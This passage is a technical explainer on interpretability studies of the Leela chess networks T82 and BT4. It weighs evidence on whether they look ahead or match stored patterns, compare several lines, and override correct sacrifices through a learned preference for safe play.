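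But a general procedure for following moves would have no obvious need for a special head for cases where the opponent recaptures. If L12H12 is specialised for those cases, T82's look-ahead is probably at least partly a collection of mechanisms for different kinds of tactics, and less like the uniform procedure of a search program.

### Could pattern recognition produce the same results?

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that the network may simply recognise patterns that span several moves. Early in training, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it would learn that the move fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can return to h6 and block the check.

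A network that had learned all this would also need information about h4. Replacing the vector there would remove the information about whether the rook can safely use the square, and the network would stop recommending the knight move. The patching result would be the same, even though the network had never calculated the sequence of moves.

The weak-network filter doesn't rule out the possibility that T82 relies on stored patterns. T82 has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, so it can store far more patterns, with far more exceptions. The puzzles that only T82 solves may require look-ahead, or just patterns that don't fit into a tiny network. The probe result has a similar weakness, because a stored pattern that includes the third move, such as a rook move to h4, would make that move easy for the probe to read.

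The commenter sees the difference in how well the ability generalises. A program that works through moves can solve an unfamiliar combination if it knows how each piece moves and can judge the final position, but a network that relies on patterns would fail if its training data had never included that type of combination.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between pattern recognition and a general algorithm. A network could learn the knight sacrifice only for these exact squares, or for the mirror image too. It could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely leave the h-file, which would also help it find captures on g6 by other pieces. With enough steps like these, pattern recognition turns into a general algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in between.

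The attention results are the best evidence that the network does more than match a long list of unrelated patterns. L12H12 and the piece-movement heads play the same roles in many puzzles with different pieces on different squares, and there is no clear reason why unrelated patterns would share them. But the network could reuse these heads without simulating the game. A rook head could supply the fact that a rook on h4 would attack along the h-file, and L12H12 could bring that fact to g6, without the network representing the whole board after Black's capture.

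Evidence of such a future board would greatly strengthen the case. Probing for one was the team's first idea for the project, but it proved difficult. A future position can be encoded in many ways, and a simple probe may work for only some of them. It was also unclear which position to look for when several futures were plausible.

The commenter proposed a different experiment, in which a network would be trained both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. One type of mate would be left out of the mate-prediction examples but not the move-choice examples. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it already knows and recognise the mate at the end, whereas one that relies on patterns would not have learned to associate that type of position with mate. Jenner expected the network to pass if the missing type was narrow, but was much less sure about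 a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

A test using the existing probe could take less work. Jenner and colleagues trained and tested the probe on puzzles from the same filtered set, so the same tactical themes probably occur in both parts. One could instead train it on puzzles without back-rank mates and test it only on back-rank mates. If it still found the third move, the network would have to encode future moves in a similar way across different tactics.

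Other work doesn't settle the question either. Mészáros and colleagues found that their cloning network plays legal and often plausible moves on unfamiliar boards, which they conclude is more than they would expect from statistical pattern matching alone. But their network is not Leela's, and look-ahead requires more than knowing how pieces move. Cruz studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues with similar methods, and writes that the results can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

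T82 therefore seems to represent upcoming moves in these puzzles as well as the present features of the board. Even if it is matching patterns, a pattern that includes the third move's square, the piece that will land there and its effect on the first move involves a good deal of look-ahead in the broad sense that Jenner and colleagues use. The experiments give much less support to the stronger claim that the network plays out the moves one by one and evaluates the result.

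### How much of Leela's play this explains

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position. They called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the conference version. The earlier phrase describes the scope more accurately, because the experiments cover only one puzzle in forty from a collection that was already unusually tactical.

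In the comments on the post, Jenner wrote that his informal impression was that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Much of the network's strength comes from choosing well in ordinary positions, and the experiments don't measure how much look-ahead contributes there. In the interview, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place, since a network probably can't switch off part of its circuitry completely, but that heuristics often determine the move without relying on it.

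The algorithm the network uses is also unknown. It might start from an attractive future move, such as mate on h4, and look for a way to prepare it. Or it might start from each possible first move and look for good follow-ups. Either algorithm would make h4 important and would require moving information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues did not break the network's vectors down into simpler features, as Lin and colleagues have since done with a Leela network.

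They also did not test whether the network compares several lines. Every puzzle in their dataset has one clearly best line, and they looked only for moves on that line. A network could examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, play a safe move chosen by heuristics. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the team's evidence for this came from a few hand-picked positions and was hard to turn into a systematic experiment.

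## How far ahead the network looks, and whether it compares lines

A search program looks deep when it follows one line for many moves, and wide when it compares several lines. The experiments on the knight sacrifice showed some depth, since T82's choice depended on information about the third move, but they didn't test width. Cruz's follow-up study tested both in the same network.

### The fifth and seventh moves

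Cruz reused the filtered puzzles for the third and fifth moves and assembled another 2,200 whose solutions are exactly seven moves long. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth, and a mate on that move is a mate in four.

Because T82's behaviour depends so much on the type of tactic, Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares where the pieces land. Each move gets a digit for its landing square, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In an 11223 puzzle, the player moves a piece and the opponent captures it, the same happens on a second square, and the fifth move lands on a third.

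Activation patching on the fifth move's target square lowered the odds of the correct first move in most groups of puzzles. The size of the effect depended on the last three moves.

| Last three moves of the line | Three-move example | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
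| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| Player captures the piece the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the third and fifth moves, which suggests that the network treats them similarly. The order holds only partly for the seventh move, where all the effects are small. The accuracy of probes also fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a network with random parameters.

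Cruz concludes that the network can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead and that the seventh move is near its limit. The experiments support a narrower claim about the squares where future moves land, because they read or disrupt only that information, and a network could store it without representing the whole future board.

The limit is also uncertain. To find enough seven-move puzzles, Cruz dropped the requirement that the opponent's first reply be obvious, and checked only that T82 would find the first three moves. In some of these puzzles, the network may have been representing a different seventh move from the solution's, and the tests would not have detected it.

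The role of the opponent's moves is less clear. As in the original study, patching the target square of the second or fourth move had no clear effect of its own when that square differed from the player's. But probes could read both moves with high accuracy, so the network does encode them. The fourth move was harder to read than the fifth, even though it is played earlier. A program that worked through the line in order would need the opponent's fourth move before it could choose the fifth. The network may instead identify a promising square for its own piece without first working out the opponent's exact reply.

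### The same head at different distances

L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's, also matters in longer puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to both the third's and the first's. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, it carries a little information from the seventh move's square to the first's.

Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism that responds to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line. But the regularity has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head should mainly carry information from the fifth move's square, but the information comes mainly from the third's.

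The direct link from the fifth move to the first also differs from how a search program works. Minimax passes results back one move at a time, so the value of the fifth move affects the third, and the third then affects the first. L12H12 acts only once in a forward pass, so it can't do both steps, though a later head could do the second. L13H3, in the next layer, carries some information from the third move's square to the first's, but nobody has shown that the two heads work as a chain.

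L12H12 has more influence when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 has more when it doesn't, though L12H17 hardly matters in three-move puzzles. No single head stands out in puzzles of types 122 and 123. T82 therefore seems to have several overlapping mechanisms, some of which it reuses at different distances.

### Two good first moves

To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz selected positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In each line, it also had to give at least 70% to one reply and at least 70% to one follow-up. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the published results cover four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

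For two candidate lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's third move often made the network more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. So the network had computed something about the continuation of both lines, including the one it was less likely to choose. Attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between the lines.

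This is good evidence that T82 handles two lines in parallel, but weaker evidence that it compares them internally. The policy head turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's score stays the same. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 0.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, B falls to about 33% and A rises to about 55%. The comparison could happen entirely in the conversion to probabilities, after the network has scored each move separately.

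The value head provides a better test, because it gives a single evaluation of the whole position. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described an experiment on a few positions with two ways to start a mating sequence. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the team interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", since either move was enough to win.

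A program that takes the better of two lines would behave like this, but so would a network that simply adds up signs of a win, because the winning probability can't rise above 100%. Suppose the log odds of winning are −2 without either mating line and each line adds 4. The network then gives a 99.8% chance of winning with both lines, 88% with one, and 12% with neither. Removing one line lowers the estimate by about 12 points, and removing both lowers it by about 88. The team tried the experiment once on a handful of positions and didn't publish it.

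Cruz also constructed positions by hand in which two different first moves each led to mate. In these, L12H12 linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other as well as to its own. Cruz interprets less clear patterns of this kind as a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. A simpler possibility is that the head connects any promising mating square with any promising first move, without tracking which belong together.

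### Tracing moves through BT4

Lin and colleagues broke the computation of BT4, the larger Leela network, into small parts. They then looked for the parts that affected a given move, rather than choosing squares and heads in advance.

A single number inside a network usually contributes to many unrelated things. To separate these, Lin and colleagues trained a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output using only a few active components:

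*z* = Top-K(*W*<sub>E</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>E</sub>),  *ŷ* = *W*<sub>D</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>D</sub>

Here *x* is the input to the MLP on one square. The first step calculates the strength of 16,384 "features" and sets all but the 30 strongest to zero. The second adds up the contributions of those 30. A similar substitute for attention, called Lorsa, also shows which squares each feature reads from. Many features have simple meanings, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "our bishop can reach this square".

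To trace a move, Lin and colleagues removed one feature at a time from BT4's residual stream and measured how much the move's probability changed. They kept the most influential features and linked two of them if removing the earlier one clearly changed the later one. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

Their main example is a position where White can give mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The queen needs support from White's bishop on d3, and three Lorsa features carry that information from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut this connection in all three, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this does more than remove the information, so the result probably overstates how much the network depends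 on these features.

Another intervention took a feature that marks squares guarded by Black's rook and copied it from g7 to h7. The network then behaved as if the rook guarded the pawn, and the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

The third finding is that deleting White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Removing the feature that marks this pawn had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's queen on h3 seem protected, so the network is less likely to move it. That can't be the full explanation, because the other leading queen move, a capture on d7, fell from 26.1% to below 1% when they deleted the pawn.

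These interventions show that BT4 combines facts about attack and defence sensibly, but a mate in one requires no look-ahead beyond the current move. The knight sacrifice on g6 from the original study is more relevant. In BT4, the pathway for this move includes features for a rook attack on h4, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. So a second Leela network, examined with a different method, also links the sacrifice to the later mate. This evidence still comes from a single position, and people labelled the features after looking at examples.

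### Separate pathways for different moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most probable moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 of each move's 100 features. When one move was much more probable than the other, the overlap was only 1.63%, or about three features. It was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square.

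In positions where BT4 was confident, removing an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the competing pathway by only 1.8%.

This fits Cruz's finding that T82 processes two lines largely independently. However, Lin and colleagues traced the pathways for individual moves, and a move's pathway doesn't necessarily include any of the moves that would follow it. The policy head scores each move from its source and target squares, so even a network that used only heuristics would probably have fairly separate pathways for different moves. Lin and colleagues describe the result as parallel reasoning and note that it matches the design of the policy head. The result supports the idea that BT4 evaluates candidate moves side by side, but it gives little evidence of how far ahead BT4 follows each one.

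### Solving mates beyond the apparent limit

In Lin and colleagues' tests, BT4 without search solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. Miłosz and colleagues also found that the same network solved about 77% of mates in four.

A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides' turns, and the signal in T82 had nearly vanished at seven. BT4 is a stronger network and may look further ahead, but its success on long mates doesn't measure how far, because it runs a new forward pass on every turn. It can choose a strong check for general reasons, then find the mate when it is fewer moves away.

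### A test with composed problems

The commenter who had argued that Leela recognises multi-move patterns published a separate test in September 2024, using the value head to check whether the network had found the reason its move was good. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, it should also evaluate the position as winning. If it has only recognised a promising pattern, it might choose the right move without evaluating the position as clearly winning.

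The commenter collected 193,704 problems by chess composers, who try to make the solution hard to guess, and checked them with Stockfish. Many composed problems ask for the fastest of several wins, which Leela was not trained to find, so the final set contained only the 1,895 positions with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. In those, it gave White an average winning chance of about 40%, whatever the length of the mate. In the problems it failed, the average was about 30%. Even when its move was correct, the estimate fell to nearly zero if White was far behind in material. Leela also found the first move more often in longer mates, whereas one would expect a player who calculates to the end to find it less often.

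The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation can't explain much of Leela's skill, though it might contribute occasionally. The low winning chances are good evidence that Leela didn't see the mate in most of these positions. The trend with mate length is weaker evidence because, as the commenter suggested, composers may give short mates more surprising first moves, since these leave fewer later moves for clever ideas. In Lichess puzzles, where nobody designed the first move to surprise, BT4's accuracy falls as mates get longer.

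Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have found the first move because it looked natural, without computing why it worked. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle the tiny network could solve. Jenner predicted that the patching effects would be smaller on the composed problems, that the tiny network would give the correct first moves a fair probability, and that Leela would often go wrong later in the line. Jenner offered to test these predictions if the commenter shared the problems.

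The commenter had considered filtering with a weak network but expected the opposite objection, that the test selected exactly the puzzles that are hard for transformers. Both objections have some merit. The filtered puzzles can show that look-ahead occurs, and the composed problems show that the network can choose a correct move without it. Neither set measures how often look-ahead decides a move in an ordinary game.

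By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Their main disagreement was conceptual. The commenter argued that a network which had learned a real search algorithm would need less stored knowledge, so it should start to discard patterns at some point in training. Jenner did not think there was such a point, having already argued that there is no sharp boundary between search and stored patterns.

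A simple next step would be to run the value test on the filtered puzzles, where the evidence for look-ahead is strongest. If Leela's estimates of winning are high there, its low estimates on composed problems probably come from their difficulty. If the estimates are still low, the information about the third move may be helping Leela choose a move without raising its estimate of winning.

### What fifteen layers allow

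Both T82 and BT4 have 15 layers, which limits how many steps they can carry out in sequence, but each layer can do many computations in parallel. Following two short lines at once may therefore be little harder than following one, while following a single line for longer requires more sequential steps. Another commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues made this argument, suggesting that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several in parallel.

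A network's number of layers isn't enough to calculate how many moves ahead it looks. If each move took two layers, 15 layers would be enough for about seven moves, but no experiment has found that the layers work this way. A network can also take shortcuts, such as a stored pattern that might cover three moves in one step, while an unfamiliar capture could need several layers.

A conventional program can use the same code for every move it examines, but a transformer like BT4 has separate parameters in each layer. If it needs to work out a bishop's moves in several layers, it has to learn how in each one. For example, the three bishop features in the queen mate are in layers 1, 7 and 8, and their outputs point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. These copies could serve successive steps of a calculation, or they could be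 redundant. The same commenter suggested that having to relearn each step may make deeper look-ahead hard to learn, which might explain why DeepMind's small networks gained little from extra layers beyond a certain depth.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) kept a network's parameters fixed and changed only an input that sets its playing skill. At higher settings, the network relied more on attention in deeper layers. This shift resembles the way human players plan further ahead as they improve, but the deeper layers could be doing something other than following longer lines.

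The network has a fixed number of layers, so it has to output a move after the last layer even if a line is still unclear. It also can't go back to try another line after finding a flaw in the first.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters at each time step, don't have this limit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied one that plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where a wrong push can be irreversible. Its internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and improved over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute before it had to commit.

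*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a network builds its plans. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. When a path fails, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can take over. This form of backtracking works because the network can keep revising the same plan.

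Transformers can have loops too. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a design that applies the same stack of layers repeatedly, so a user can add computation at run time without retraining. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reports that some looped models stop when their internal state settles. A chess network built this way could use more steps on a sharp position than on a quiet one, as a search does.

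### How to tell the explanations apart

The experiments so far leave open three explanations of how Leela solves tactical puzzles. It might follow one promising line, evaluate several lines and choose the best, or recognise many stored patterns that include future moves. Two tests together could distinguish between these explanations. In the first, researchers would take a position with two winning lines and make the network treat the third move of its preferred line as impossible. The second, like the experiment the commenter proposed, would test the network on a tactic left out of its training data.

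| If the network | When its preferred line is blocked | On the tactic missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one line | It falls back on a move that looks safe or natural | It still finds short examples |
| Compares several lines | It switches to the second winning line and still evaluates the position as winning | It still finds short examples, and can switch between them |
| Uses stored patterns | It may switch, if it has learned both patterns | It mostly fails |

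The first test alone can't rule out pattern recognition, because a network that has learned both tactics as patterns could also switch. Researchers would need to test the network on the missing tactic.

Changing one piece on the board is an easier test, but it rules out fewer explanations. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. When they altered one piece so that the best move changed, the model found the new move 39.5% of the time. Copying the answer from the most similar training position worked only 6.7% of the time. The model had therefore learned more than individual examples, but a learned pattern with enough exceptions could produce this result without look-ahead.

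Tests of search should also include the opponent's choices. Puzzles with one obvious reply don't test whether the network finds the opponent's most damaging answer, which is half of what minimax does. Suppose a tempting capture works against one natural reply but loses to another. If the network rejects the capture because it has found the losing reply, hiding the information about that reply should make the network more likely to choose the capture, while hiding the harmless reply should make almost no difference. Patching could test this in many positions if researchers looked for a rise in the probability of a bad move. Experiments so far have mostly looked for a fall in the probability of a good one.

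## Correct moves found inside the network and then overridden

When Leela's T82 network gets a tactical puzzle wrong, the right move was often its first choice at an earlier layer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* by reading a choice of move from every layer. In the latest version of the paper, from October 2026 and retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they test why this happens and argue that the network often finds a winning sacrifice by looking ahead, then drops it because of a learned preference for safe play.

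### Reading a move from every layer

T82 has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and normally produces its policy after the last one. A method called the logit lens, first used on language models, gives a provisional policy at an earlier layer. It passes that layer's vectors to the policy head as if the later layers had added nothing. (A logit is a move's score before the program converts the scores to probabilities.)

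This is simple in most modern language models, where each layer adds its results to the residual stream and otherwise leaves it alone. Leela also rescales the stream after every addition:

**h**′ = LayerNorm(*k***h** + attention(**h**))

**h**<sub>next</sub> = LayerNorm(*k***h**′ + MLP(**h**′))

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The constant *k* is about 2.34. A vector taken after layer 5 has missed 18 of these rescalings, so the policy head can't be expected to decode it correctly.

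Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the vector through the remaining layers with the attention and MLP outputs set to zero. They keep the rescaling but remove the biases, because later layers add those too. Keeping the biases changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Other versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that this study is about. But the policy head was trained to read only the last layer's vectors, so the untrained lens may miss useful information that an early layer contains in a form the head can't use.

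### Strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues entered the policy from each layer in a tournament, where each pair played 200 openings with both colours. To set the rating scale, they included Leela's policy network and fixed its rating at 2292, the rating it had in DeepMind's tournament.

| Policy read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
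| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2,268 |

The ratings climb quickly up to layer 5, rise only 89 points over the next five layers, and then rise almost 1,200 over the last four. Each layer's policy also played as a bot on Lichess, where the final output reached a rapid rating of 2237, compared with 1637 for layer 13 and 1008 for layer 10.

The last layer alone adds 598 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 97% against the policy from layer 13. Some of that gain may arise because the lens decodes layer 13 poorly. Still, the last layer seems to greatly improve the network's play overall, even though it discards many correct puzzle moves.

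In 10,000 positions from computer games, the network's ranking of moves had little in common with its final ranking until about layer 12. The spread of the probabilities hardly changed, so the layers mostly reordered the moves rather than concentrating probability on one. The first version of the paper contrasts this with language models, whose predictions typically converge smoothly.

In one puzzle that T82 solves, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing a knight on g3. The policy at the input favours queen moves, and after layer 0 it favours captures. At layer 9 it gives 49% to a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it gives 52% to a rook move. The knight sacrifice reaches 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

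### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where some earlier layer ranks the correct first move highest but the final output does not. To find cases that were likely to require look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required T82 to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. T82 solved 23,601 other puzzles that passed similar filters.

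In the paper's main example, Black can force mate in two. Black's queen captures on f1 with check, White's king takes the queen, and Black's rook mates on d1. The table shows the probabilities of the queen capture and of the three moves that T82 ultimately ranks above it.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 66.5% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
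| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The final choice, queen to c8, is a retreat to Black's back rank that leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation. The value head gives Black a 0.3% chance of winning after this move and a 99.8% chance after the capture.

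The left-hand column shows why a correct move at an early layer doesn't prove that the network has found the mate. Layer 0 gives nearly all its probability to four queen captures, three of which lose, so it probably favours the correct move because that move is a capture. At layer 12, the correct move jumps to 88% and the three losing captures fall to a combined 6%, which looks much more like the network has found the mate.

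Other cases are less dramatic. In one, a rook sacrifice that wins material falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12%, but the two rook moves that overtake it keep the game about level. In another, a queen sacrifice narrowly loses first place, with 35.99% against 36.12% for the move that replaces it. The replacement can also be a capture rather than a quiet move. One position has a mate that starts with a queen sacrifice on c8, but T82 captures on a7 with the queen instead.

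Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, including T82 and four others with 10 or 15 layers and different widths. They tested the cause only in T82.

### Sacrifices, quiet moves and the value head

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solver's material falls below its starting level at some point in the solution. The solution nearly always starts with a capture, check or sacrifice, but T82 plays a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles.

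An earlier version of the paper compared the rate of sacrifices with the rate among solved puzzles in a general collection, which was only about a quarter. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the filter selects for sacrifices, as it did for Jenner and colleagues. A comparison with the 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the filters would be fairer.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move T82 chose. These ratings come from separate forward passes, run after the program plays each move on the board, so they don't show that the two heads disagree about the same position. In the puzzle position itself, the value head usually misses the win as well.

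| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the low estimate is consistent with the policy's mistake. If the program picked moves at random according to the policy, its chance of winning would be

*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*m*) · *V*(position after *m*)

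where *V* is the solver's chance of winning. For forgotten puzzles the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 points of this, because the policy gives it 16.9% on average and it wins about 76% of the time.

This result complicates the test with composed problems, in which a low winning estimate counted as evidence that Leela had not found the mate. A low estimate can also occur when earlier layers rank the winning move first and the final layer ranks it lower. The result also helps explain why T82 solves more puzzles by value maximisation than by policy, since evaluating the position after each move gives the network another chance to detect the win.

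### Signs of look-ahead in the failed puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' patching, attention and probe experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found patterns similar to those in solved puzzles. If T82 had failed the forgotten puzzles because it hadn't looked ahead, these patterns should have been missing or much weaker.

In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited the test, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the correct first move further than 95% of patches to random squares did. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the mate-in-two example, deleting the one weight in attention head L12H12 that carries information from d1 to f1 lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of four more heads tested from the follow-up study by Cruz, L12H17 and L13H3 behaved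 much like L12H12, and the other two had no visible effect.

Information about the third move is therefore usually present, but the earlier layers may not have needed it to rank the correct move first. To test whether they did, Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles where layer 13 still preferred the correct move and deleted the same weight in L12H12, then the corresponding weight in L13H3 as well.

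| Weights deleted | Correct move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| Third move's square to first move's, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Third move's square to first move's, in both heads | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in both heads | 7.5% |

The patching test had found look-ahead in all 2,068 of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues treat the 29.9% and 44.4% as lower bounds, since the same information could reach the first move's square by other routes. That is reasonable, but the results are also consistent with an earlier layer having picked the right move by simpler means in many of the puzzles.

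A puzzle counts as forgotten even if only one early layer ranked the correct move first, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Layer 13 ranks the correct move first in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, or 44%. In the rest, the move lost first place before the final layer. Some of those are probably like the queen capture at layer 0, where a bias toward captures happened to favor the correct move. The claim that T82 computes a solution and then rejects it is best supported for the puzzles where layer 13 still ranks the correct move first but no longer does so when the look-ahead weights are deleted.

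### A preference for safe play

Safe play in chess means protecting one's own king, limiting the opponent's threats and not giving up material for an attack. Giving away the queen is bad in most positions, so a network that learns to avoid such moves will usually be right. Sandmann and colleagues propose that this preference for safe play, which they call a safety prior, overrides the correct move when that move is a sacrifice.

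To measure the preference, they used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 whose evaluation function still had separate terms for things like king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated how much the policy's moves would change a given term *c* on average:

Δ*c* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)]

Suppose a layer gives a 60% probability to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 centipawns and 40% to a move that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, or +8 centipawns.

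In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. The later layers put more weight on king safety and reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the hypothesis, but the network also gets much stronger over those layers, and stronger players might defend better for other reasons.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the preference directly, using a method called steering. They calculated which small change to a layer's vectors would most increase the final policy's preference for a given term, and averaged it over positions from ordinary games. Then they added this direction to the vector on every square:

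**h**′ = **h** + α · *n* · **v**

Here **v** is the unit-length direction, *n* is the average length of the layer's vectors, and α sets the strength. A negative α reduces the term's influence on the network.

The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. The researchers chose the steering strength on a random half of DeepMind's 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. On average, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering also recovered 71.7% of the large set of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few used for tuning.

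On all 10,000 puzzles, the same setting solved 519 that T82 had failed but missed 129 that T82 had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 puzzles were forgotten, roughly two fifths of T82's failures.

It also follows that about 240 of the 519 gains were puzzles no layer had solved. Removing an override doesn't obviously explain those, because there was no correct earlier choice to restore. Steering probably also makes the network favour sharp moves in general, which helps in puzzles because the answer is usually a sharp move.

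Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They measured how well each of Stockfish's terms distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves, and compared that with how much steering by the term helped. Terms that distinguished the move types better tended to help more, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety terms (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the enemy king's weakness) helped clearly more than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only slightly more than predicted and worked only in the last layers. Steering along fifty random directions helped much less than steering by the best safety terms.

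Steering at layer 2 gives further evidence of an override. Increasing, at this layer, the weight the network gives to exposing the enemy king raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%, though the steered network failed 186 that T82 had solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its unsteered level through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in log odds appeared in the final layer. So even this early change helped mainly by weakening the final layer's suppression of the correct move.

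The experiments are good evidence that a preference related to safe play contributes to these failures. They don't identify the parts of the network that produce it, and Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever T82 has learned. The steering tests used only puzzles, so it's unclear how steering would affect T82's strength in full games. As with the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions, better results on puzzles could come with weaker play in games.

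### What the training search would have chosen

T82's policy was trained to match the visit counts of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search also preferred the quiet moves, T82 would only be reproducing its training targets. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings from T82's training run and compared the visit counts with the policies from the last two layers.

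| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of the correct move, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average policy loss, layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
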